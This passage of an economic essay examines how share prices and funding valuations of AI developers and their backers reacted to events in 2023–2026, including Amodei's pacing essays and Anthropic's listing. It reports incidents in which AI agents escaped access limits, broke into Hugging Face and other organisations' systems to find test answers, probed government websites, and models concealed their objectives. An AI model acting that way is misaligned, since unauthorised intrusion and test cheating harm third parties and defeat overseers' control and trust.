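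OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so analysts have to look for a share-price reaction in listed companies that own part of OpenAI or sell to it. Most of these companies have other large businesses. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, or roughly 3.4% of Microsoft's market value, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would take about 0.3% off Microsoft's. If Microsoft's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, an abnormal fall would need to be about 2.6% to stand out from normal variation. OpenAI would have to lose about three-quarters of its value to cause a fall that large.

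The share price of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, gives a stronger signal of how investors react to news about OpenAI. SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI by October 2026 and owned about 13% of it, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). If that stake made up half the value of SoftBank's shares, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would lower SoftBank's share price by 5%. But SoftBank also borrows heavily, and its shares swing widely for other reasons.

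Some cryptocurrency exchanges offer futures that track what OpenAI or Anthropic would be worth if listed. Taboga (2026) uses these futures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* but warns that thin trading and an unusual mix of participants may make their prices less informative.

### What published studies have found

The published studies mostly concern companies that use AI. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, and a loss of 0.13% over three days across the financial industry. The −21.04% average comes from only five American firms, so one or two bad cases could account for most of it. For example, if four of the firms had lost 5% each, the fifth would have had to lose about 85% to produce that average.

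Italy blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns. Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni compared Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe and found that those more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Investors thought that losing ChatGPT would hurt these firms, but the result is little evidence of whether they thought it was dangerous.

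The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, found that a firm's shares did better around the announcement if it had a deeper presence in the EU and was also hiring AI staff faster. The effect was stronger for the kinds of AI that the proposal classed as high-risk. Investors apparently expected the rules to favour firms used to European regulation, so a strict law may raise the share prices of some of the companies it covers. But the proposal came more than a year before ChatGPT and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

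*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Shares that usually rise with the AI industry beat other shares around the release dates. A more capable model can bring more profit and more danger, and investors in these companies gave more weight to the profit. We would expect this if the harm would fall mainly on other people, but also if investors had considered the danger and judged it small.

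*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings and found that the filings tend to start covering a harm only where someone can hold the company to account for it. The paper leaves it to future research to link the incidents to share prices. That research could show whether the incidents that companies left out cost them nothing or created financial risks that investors should have heard about.

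### From Altman's removal to DeepSeek

Individual events are easier to follow, although each is only one observation. The table subtracts the move in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, unless another index is named. The subtraction was done before rounding.

| Date | News | Share price | Market | Abnormal return | Other news and problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov 2023 | OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, Sam Altman | Microsoft −1.7% | +0.1% | −1.8% | News came about half an hour before the close |
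| 20 Nov 2023 | Microsoft offers Altman a job | Microsoft +2.1% | +0.7% | +1.3% | Nvidia's results due the next day |
| 26 Feb 2024 | Google has paused Gemini's images of people | Alphabet −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.1% | Doubts about Google's place in AI search |
| 30 Sep 2024 | California's governor has vetoed SB 1047 | Alphabet +1.2%; Nvidia 0.0% | +0.4% | +0.7%; −0.4% | Veto partly expected; speech by the head of the Federal Reserve |
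| 27 Jan 2025 | Investors react to DeepSeek R1 | Nvidia −17.0% | −1.5% | −15.5% | Company results season |
| 20 Nov 2026 | General fall in technology shares | SoftBank −16.6% at its low | Nikkei 225 −4.9% at its low | −11.7% | No safety news; lows may not have coincided |
| 3 Dec 2026 | Warnings about encryption | Anthropic +7.1% by early afternoon | about −0.4% | about +7.5% | Possible entry to the Nasdaq-100 index |

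Microsoft's shares lost 1.8% more than the market in the last minutes of trading after OpenAI removed Altman, and regained most of that loss the next trading day. By 22 November, when OpenAI had agreed to take him back, Microsoft was just over half a percentage point behind the market. Investors had worried more about Microsoft losing a valuable partner than about whatever had concerned the board.

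Alphabet's fall in February 2024 was larger, but the product failure behind it was far from catastrophic. Gemini, Google's AI model, had produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. On 22 February Google stopped it from generating images of people, and the shares dropped two trading days later. Investors were mainly worried that Google was mishandling a technology that could threaten its search business. Their reaction suggests that public embarrassment can lower a developer's share price, which may push it to test its products for failures that customers notice.

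California's SB 1047 is a more direct test of how investors value safety rules. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. If investors had expected the bill to be expensive for the companies it covered, its veto should have raised their share prices. After the veto, Microsoft beat the market by 0.1 percentage points, Meta by 0.5 and Alphabet by 0.7, all well within normal daily variation. The governor had already voiced doubts about the bill, so prices may have reflected much of the news before the veto. Still, if investors had seen an even chance of a veto and expected the law to cost Alphabet 5% of its value, its shares should have risen about 2.5% more than the market.

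The reaction to DeepSeek was about twenty times as large as Alphabet's after the veto. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and claimed that it had trained the model cheaply. Taboga reports that prices moved mainly a week later, after analysts had studied the claim and people had started using the model. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, and investors feared that its customers would need fewer of them. Nvidia fell 15.5 percentage points against the S&P 500, but only about 8 points against the index of semiconductor shares, which itself lost 9.1%.

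Shares in listed Chinese AI developers also fell after the release of a rival Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Taboga found that Zhipu AI lost 35.1% in two trading days and MiniMax lost 17.1%. Both companies depend heavily on selling models. Alibaba, which also builds models but is much more diversified, lost 0.7%. This suggests that investors can react sharply to news that threatens a listed developer's revenue. Taboga does not claim that the release caused these falls, because the same days brought company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

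### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into another company's systems should have been the best test of whether investors care about loss of control. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, dates the announcement to 21 July 2026. Without orders from any company's staff, the models had found an unknown software flaw, escaped the limits on their internet access and reached Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for the answers to a test.

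However, the timing makes any share-price reaction hard to interpret. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, though OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July as well. The announcement came only two trading days after the end of the period that Taboga studied, which included war news and falling chip shares. Two days after the announcement, members of Congress introduced two bills on advanced AI, one of which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. A long window would include the effects of the bills and possible new rules, while a short one could miss the reaction of investors who needed time to understand the incident, as they had with DeepSeek.

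Microsoft's shares could hardly have shown a reaction anyway, for the reason given above. If SoftBank's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a fall of 8% in its shares might have stood out. If the OpenAI stake made up half of SoftBank's value, OpenAI's value would have had to fall by about 16% to cause that. Investors could therefore have marked OpenAI down by 10% because of the break-in without a visible change in either share price. OpenAI's later fundraising doesn't settle whether they did, because funding rounds take months to negotiate and don't show what investors thought on the day.

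Share-price reactions to OpenAI's later pauses are even harder to interpret, because each pause combined a sign of danger with an act of caution. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In late September it paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. If SoftBank's shares fell on such a day, investors might have been worried about the agents or the lost training time, and if the shares rose, investors might have been reassured by the pause.

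On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A day later Bloomberg reported the company's plans for its autumn funding round. Share-price changes measured over even two days around the shelving would therefore mix the effect of losing a product with the effect of good news about funding.

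Shareholders would discipline dangerous conduct only if they lowered a developer's share price more for the danger than for pausing development in response. An analyst could separate the two reactions only if the developer disclosed the danger some days before announcing its response. Quick responses are better for safety, so the clearest data would come from companies that delay theirs.

### 14 September 2026

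Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September 2026. He called for outside monitors inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Altman and others quickly supported him. Investors had two days of news to react to when stock markets opened on Monday.

| Company | Move | When | Place in the AI industry |
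|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | Tokyo close | Owns part of OpenAI |
| Intel | −6% | Monday trading | Makes chips |
| AMD | −4% | Monday trading | Makes AI chips |
| Nvidia | −3% | Monday trading | Makes most AI training chips |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Morning | Rents out computing; part-owner of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Meta | +1.4% | Morning | Buys chips and builds its own models |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning | Buys chips; part-owner of OpenAI |
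| Alphabet | almost +2% | Morning | Buys chips, builds models; part-owner of Anthropic |

SoftBank's closing price is from Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*, the chipmakers' falls are from the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, and the morning prices are from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Some chip shares recovered part of their losses during the day, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*, so the difference between chipmakers' share price moves and those of their customers was probably widest in the morning.

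By mid-morning an index of American semiconductor shares had fallen almost 6%. Alphabet had done nearly 8 percentage points better than the index, and Nvidia nearly 3 points better. Nvidia's abnormal return relative to the whole market depends on what we assume about its β and the market's move that day. If its β is 1.7 and the market fell 1%, its 3.15% loss leaves an abnormal return of about −1.5%. If the market didn't move, the whole loss is abnormal.

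Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell AI infrastructure far more than the companies that buy it. If developers train fewer large models, they need fewer chips. This fits the fall in chipmakers' shares, but Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that frontier developers use, lost 3%, while Intel, which sells few of them, lost 6%. If investors had been thinking mainly about frontier training, we would expect Nvidia to have lost more than Intel. They may have sold chip shares in general, especially the more speculative ones.

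Luria also suggested that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta gained because, if AI progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and keep earning money from the ones they have. A company worth $4 trillion gains $64 billion when its shares rise 1.6%. If it spends $200 billion a year on data centres, it would save that much by cutting one year's spending by about a third, ignoring any profit the new capacity would have earned. The explanation could therefore plausibly account for gains of this size. It fits Amazon less well, because Amazon also spends heavily on data centres and its shares fell.

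Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought that a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would let Meta and other developers catch up. If he was right, Meta's investors were pleased by its competitors' caution, not by caution in general. In the race described earlier, too, one company's delay is worth money to its rivals.

A third possibility, that the essay made investors afraid of the technology itself, is implied by the phrase "doomsday trade" in Fortune's headline but fits the share prices poorly. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all build advanced models, and an accident or a strict law would hurt them too. If investors had come to think a disaster was more likely, these shares should have fallen along with the chipmakers'. Investors had already known about the Hugging Face break-in for weeks, and that weekend they mostly learned that the leading developers wanted to go more slowly.

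Luria said that no developer had announced a moratorium on training, and Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no material slowdown. An investor who saw a 10% chance of a slowdown that would cut Nvidia's value by 30% would value the shares 3% lower. The small fall could therefore mean that investors thought a slowdown would be severe but unlikely.

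SoftBank's much larger fall had several causes that have nothing to do with safety. Altman had just told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which delayed SoftBank's chance to cash in its stake. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, notes that Bloomberg had reported a new loan larger than SoftBank's $10 billion target, and Mint adds that SoftBank was preparing to sell ¥1 trillion of bonds to the public. More debt and a later payout make SoftBank a riskier investment even if OpenAI's value doesn't change. Yugo Tsuboi of Daiwa Securities did connect the fall to OpenAI, saying investors worried the company might be worth less than they had expected.

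It was also a bad day for shares generally. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase that week at about 86%. High rates reduce the value of distant profits and make SoftBank's debts more expensive, but they can't easily explain why Alphabet rose while chipmakers fell, because the share prices of both depend on distant profits. That split is therefore better evidence of a reaction to the slowdown talk than any single company's fall.

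SoftBank's other large share price falls confirm that an 11% drop is weak evidence by itself that investors are reacting to safety news. The shares were down more than 13.5% at one point on a Friday in June, which wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Schock* (2026) blamed on infrastructure costs and doubts about OpenAI, among other things. On 20 November they fell further than they had after Amodei's essay, without any safety news to explain it.

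### Anthropic's shares since the listing

Anthropic's listing gave investors a developer whose shares they could sell as soon as they heard of a danger. The first large fall had other causes. On 20 November, the day after the debut, the shares traded about 10% lower. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) attributed this to doubts about the returns on AI spending, possible political obstacles to data centres and trouble in Nvidia's leadership. The following Wednesday the shares touched $73.85, below the $83 that the first buyers had paid.

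On Monday 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay, which proposed a federal law for the most advanced developers. According to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, its main points were:

- risk assessments before developers train a frontier model or use it internally, and public reports of serious incidents
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release
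- independent examiners inside each company, with almost the same access as staff
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to build its successor
- a federal agency that sets capability thresholds and can block models that cross them without adequate safeguards

Anthropic, a listed developer, said it would try a voluntary 14-day wait. It had also moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. These precautions had a definite downside for the company, and the date of the news is known. The shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45.

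Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported the rise alongside the essay, but the rise is weak evidence that investors reward restraint. It added about $200 billion to Anthropic's market value, more than twice what analysts expected the company to earn in yearly revenue by December. A six-week delay and a proposal without a sponsor in Congress can hardly be worth that much. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the model delay as bad news for the shares and attributes the rise partly to a higher revenue estimate and to the index company MSCI's decision to add Anthropic to its indexes, which would make index funds buy the shares.

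Shares in cybersecurity companies also rose that day, with Palo Alto Networks up 10.1% and Cloudflare up 11.8%. Rules for AI developers would do little for these companies. But Anthropic published papers the same day on theoretical attacks that an internal Claude model had discovered against encryption methods. Investors could have seen this as a reason for customers to spend more on security.

The later days support this. On 2 December eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to adopt new encryption quickly. On 3 December Anthropic's shares reached a record $123.18. They were up 7.1% in the early afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), while the S&P 500 was slightly down. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* also mentions J.P. Morgan's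 forecast that the shares would join the Nasdaq-100, another index that many funds copy.

Bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell about 11% on the same day, though US agencies had said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat to current systems. The owners of the roughly 20 million bitcoins in existence lost about $130 billion. Traders seem to have taken evidence that an AI model could undermine security as bad news for the people who depend on that security and good news for the model's developer. The evidence showed how capable Claude was, and companies would need to pay for better protection.

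Nothing in this record shows investors lowering a developer's share price because of a catastrophic danger. The clearest penalty for a developer's mistake, Alphabet's in 2024, followed an embarrassing product. Investors didn't consistently punish caution either. When a slowdown seemed more likely, they sold shares in chipmakers but bought shares in companies that might save money or catch up. Anthropic's shares rose on the day its delay became public, though good news could have hidden a modest penalty for the delay, since a rise of 15.9% could mask even a 5% loss.

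That one day weakens a common excuse for rushing, because it is a large counterexample to any chief executive's claim that shareholders would never forgive a six-week delay. But the company's revenue was growing very fast, and investors might be less patient with a developer that was falling behind.

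## Valuations in funding rounds and the Anthropic listing

An investor who buys a stake directly from a developer is better placed to charge for risk than one who trades its shares on the day of bad news, because she has weeks to study the company and can bargain over the price, invest less or attach conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money in the autumn of 2026, a few months after disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Institutional Investor. These deals are a good place to look for evidence that investors pay less for riskier conduct.

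### OpenAI's autumn round

In September OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 64% above its valuation in March, so its managers do not seem to have expected a penalty for the break-in. By 12 November it had received $15 billion of the $30 billion or more it wanted, at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In early December it was still trying to reach $20 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

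Investors therefore paid 47% more than in March but 11% less than OpenAI had asked. Those who explained themselves to the Financial Times were worried about the valuation, losses and figures they found hard to interpret, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. They did not give dangerous conduct as a reason for the discount. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, more than Anthropic had lost since its founding. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. One adviser to wealthy investors said that none of his clients wanted the shares.

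The concern closest to safety was political. Landymore mentions anxiety about a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* mentions possible new obstacles to building data centres. The summer's incidents had made strict rules more likely, so they may have indirectly caused part of the reduction in price. But any such effect applied to the whole industry. In the same weeks, prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares cut the value they were discussing from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

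Even a discount imposed because of OpenAI's conduct would have cost the company little. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it has to give up 1.6% of its shares, compared with 1.43% at $1.4 trillion. The difference is worth about $2 billion to the existing owners, or roughly two weeks of operating losses. The $10 billion shortfall in the amount raised matters more, because that money would have paid for almost ten weeks of losses. So investors who wanted to restrain a developer that spends this fast would probably achieve more by withholding money than by negotiating a lower valuation.

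### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, which it then postponed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune in September that "given everything happening with safety", it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). A few weeks later he said that Wall Street investors expect short-term results, which could conflict with slowing down for safety, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ (*OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*).

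If Altman is right, public shareholders would push a developer towards more risk, the opposite of what advocates of market discipline hope for. But he had other reasons to wait. In June, before the break-in, he was considering a delay to 2027 because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Reena Aggarwal, a finance professor at Georgetown University, pointed to volatile markets and high interest rates to explain why so many technology companies were waiting (Taube, *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*). TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic's successful listing put further pressure on OpenAI, which now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

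A listing would also have required OpenAI to describe the summer's incidents in a prospectus, and buyers of the shares can sue if a prospectus is misleading. This might have helped investors discipline the company, since its private investors learn only what it agrees to show them. By staying private, OpenAI avoided both this disclosure and the pressure for quick results that Altman feared.

### What Anthropic told its investors

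Anthropic warned buyers of its shares in its prospectus that AI could endanger humanity, and acknowledged that some of its own staff share this concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could damage the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

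Anthropic linked these dangers to business costs. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes its warning that it might discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at great expense. An accident at any other developer could also hurt its business by causing public anger and strict new rules, according to the Associated Press report in Mint.

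Mowshowitz was more troubled by the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic intends to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and argues that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors were therefore being asked to fund a process close to the one that the company lists in its risk factors as a possible cause of loss of control.

Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect the company, since a buyer who has read a warning will find it harder to claim deception. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that a sprawling list of risks is normal. A company therefore loses little by mentioning extinction. An estimate of the odds of a defined accident, like those modelling firms produce for catastrophe bonds, would have been more useful to investors and more awkward for Anthropic.

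### The price of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to Particle's *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO*. When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, outsiders thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The market for AI shares then weakened, and Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it sell them at $83.

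| Date | Developer | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Raises $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Raises $65 billion | About $965 billion |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Asks for at least $30 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI | Has received the first $11 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | Sells shares at $83 | About $1.5 trillion |
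| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | First trade at $111.50 | More than $2 trillion |
| 4 December 2026 | Anthropic | Closes at $126 | About $2.3 trillion |

The Anthropic figures from November onwards are fully diluted, so they include shares the company has promised but not yet issued. The last figure assumes about 18 billion shares, the same number as at the listing. Many news reports count only issued shares, which gives $1.66 trillion for 4 December.

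A group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the day the company set its offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares opened 34% above that price the next morning and closed 17% above it, at $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). They slipped below the offer price in their first week but recovered quickly, and by 4 December they had gained 37% in five trading days. They rose 4% that day, while Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft fell on a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target (*Anthropic-Aktie*).

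Companies commonly sell their first shares for less than the market will pay, so the 17% rise doesn't mean that buyers had demanded a discount for danger. The earlier drop from a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion doesn't mean this either, because AI shares in general fell at the same time.

We can also compare the two developers by what investors paid for each dollar of sales. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, or about $68 billion a year, so its offer price was about 22 times yearly revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, which makes its price 25 times revenue. OpenAI had the more notorious break-in, larger losses and, by then, slower growth, but its shares weren't cheaper on this measure. Private investors usually get preferred shares, which repay them before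 ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company for a low price, so a private company's headline valuation somewhat overstates its value. OpenAI's investors had also agreed their price before the report that its growth had stalled. A comparison of two companies that differ in so many ways can't rule out a small penalty for the break-in, but it gives no sign of one.

### Whether a high price means that investors ignore the danger

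A high price, like a low spread on a bank's bonds, is compatible with several beliefs about risk. Investors who value a company at $1.5 trillion when it warns of human extinction may think the danger remote, expect other people to bear the loss, or accept the danger only at a lower price and expect growth to outweigh it. The valuation therefore doesn't show that they don't care about the warning.

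A standard formula for companies with steadily growing profits shows how growth can hide a charge for risk. Let C be next year's profit, r the yearly return that investors require, g the yearly growth of profit, and h the yearly chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. The company is then worth roughly

V = C / (r + h − g).

The table uses invented numbers, with C = $60 billion and r = 12%.

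| Yearly chance of ruin (h) | Value if profits grow 8% a year | Value if profits grow 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,500bn | $2,000bn |
| 0.1% | $1,463bn | $1,935bn |
| 1% | $1,200bn | $1,500bn |

An investor who ignores the danger and expects 8% growth will pay $1.5 trillion, and so will one who expects 9% growth and a 1% chance of ruin every year. The second investor would pay $500 billion more if there were no danger. Nobody can estimate an AI developer's long-run growth to within one percentage point, so nobody can tell these two investors apart from the price.

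Analysts disagree by far more than this. In November, according to MarketBeat, Arete Research set a price target of $300, or about $4 trillion for the issued shares. New Constructs, another research firm, had said in October that the whole company might be worth as little as $144 billion. A 10% discount for catastrophe would not be detectable in a range that wide.

We should therefore ask whether the price changes when the developer's conduct does, not how high the price is. In the example with 9% growth, a developer that halved its yearly chance of ruin from 1% to 0.5% would gain 14% in value, or about $214 billion, which would pay for a great deal of testing. But investors would have to believe that the risk had fallen, and neither developer gives them a way to check.

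If a developer reduced only the harm to other people, h and g would not change, so V would stay the same however well informed its investors were.

### What investors ask before they pay

The questions investors ask during due diligence, before they commit money, show what they think could hurt them. At pitch meetings before the listing, they asked Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, about competition, pressure on profit margins from free models, and delays in building data centres. The source, 0dev's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, is an anonymous summary and deserves limited weight, but it is consistent with what OpenAI's backers said.

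Professional analysts went a little further. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, scored Anthropic on several risks before the prospectus appeared. It expected investors to demand a higher return if the company couldn't show how it would avoid depending on a few chip and cloud suppliers after 2029. Its governance score had the widest range, from 5.5 to 8.5, depending on who would control the company. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* (Lauricella), the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes also discussed models "going rogue", alongside opposition to data centres.

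Angelo Calvello, a pension trustee and a columnist for Institutional Investor, thinks few large investors ask about the danger that advanced AI behaves in ways its developers never intended, which he calls "currently unpriced". He argues that lenders demand audited accounts and covenants from a company but have no equivalent for a model's behaviour under stress. A pension fund that invests through a private-equity firm learns only what the firm passes on, and he believes that almost nobody asks these firms whether they looked at safety. Calvello offers no survey, and large investors may ask questions in private that a columnist doesn't hear about.

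He suggests asking who outside the company can verify its controls, how quickly the fund would learn of a failure, what the fund would lose if the system harmed someone else, and whether anyone has the authority to halt a release and has ever used it. Some are easier to answer than others. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, so an investor who had asked during those days whether any controls had failed would have been wrongly reassured. The question about halting a release is better because it concerns a decision that people in the company either made or didn't. By the end of September, OpenAI could have pointed to the training it had paused and the model it had shelved.

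### Sovereign funds, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Gulf governments want to earn a return on their shares in AI developers, but they also want to build an AI industry at home before their oil income declines. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to take part in a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and xAI agreed to build a data centre with Humain, the Saudi company that later invested in xAI. These aims give Gulf governments a reason to want developers to grow quickly. State-owned funds could in principle be the most careful investors, because a government can wait decades for a return and its citizens would be among the victims of a catastrophe, whereas a venture fund would lose only its stake. But there is no public sign that any Gulf fund has asked a developer to slow down.

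Anthropic has also taken Gulf money, although it warns in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei accepted that such investments would enrich authoritarian rulers but thought Anthropic would struggle to compete without the money. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's next funding round.

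xAI is the clearest example of a developer raising money during a scandal. Around the new year of 2026, users of its Grok model generated large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. On 6 January xAI announced a $20 billion funding round, which included Humain's $3 billion and exceeded its target by $5 billion. Most of the investors had probably committed before the scandal, so the timing doesn't show that they approved. But it was a good moment to hold out for better safeguards, and no investor publicly did. SpaceX bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, but Elon Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of what outsiders thought.

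Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is the best evidence that investors don't always demand speed. It promised to release nothing until it had built a safe system more intelligent than humans, and to insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave it $1 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion, though it had no product either time. But Sutskever was one of the most famous researchers in the field, and investors may have been paying for his talent and merely tolerating his promise. They also put in only about 2.5% of what investors gave OpenAI in March 2026 alone, and it is easier to wait a long time for a return on the smaller amount.

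### Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic responds that investors needn't demand safety because customers already do. It sells mostly to businesses and presents itself to them as the careful developer. If this brings in revenue, shareholders benefit from safety without thinking about catastrophe.

Anthropic's sales are consistent with the claim. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with the company in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. On average, customers spent about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier. But Landymore credits Anthropic's lead among businesses to its agents and coding tools, and customers who wanted only the best coding tool would have bought it too. To separate demand for safety from demand for capability, we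 would need to know whether customers choose a safer model over an equally capable one, or pay extra for it, and nobody has published such a comparison.

The summer's incidents are a weak test of whether customers punish safety failures. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins at the end of July, yet its third-quarter revenue exceeded its revenue for the whole first half of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its annualized business revenue doubled in the same quarter. Customers seem to have punished neither company, perhaps because they judged that a test gone wrong had nothing to do with the product they were buying. When OpenAI's growth did stall in the autumn, the Wall Street Journal blamed the sluggish debut of its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI had also just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, and that decision may explain some of the lost revenue.

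Anthropic has lost customers by refusing to allow some uses of its models. In February 2026 it would not let the US government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The defence department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Some businesses may have bought more because they admired the refusal, but Anthropic did not claim this in its warning.

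Some evidence suggests that investors accept small delays. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, and buyers still paid more than the top of the price range. *Anthropic-Aktie* claims that investors took the six-week delay announced on 30 November as a sign of strength, but this is hard to establish because there was other good news that day.

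Anthropic's own plans may be the best evidence of how far customers reward restraint. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside examiners on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. If customers paid enough for restraint to make up for falling behind, Anthropic could slow down alone and its shareholders would approve. Its managers know their customers better than outsiders do, and they evidently don't expect customers to pay that much.

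## Whether investors made banks safer

Investors who marked a developer down for dangerous conduct would make people safer only if its managers then behaved differently. There are too few frontier developers, with too short a record, to test whether managers respond to prices this way. Banks are again the best place to look for evidence, because there are hundreds of them.

### Whether managers respond to falling prices

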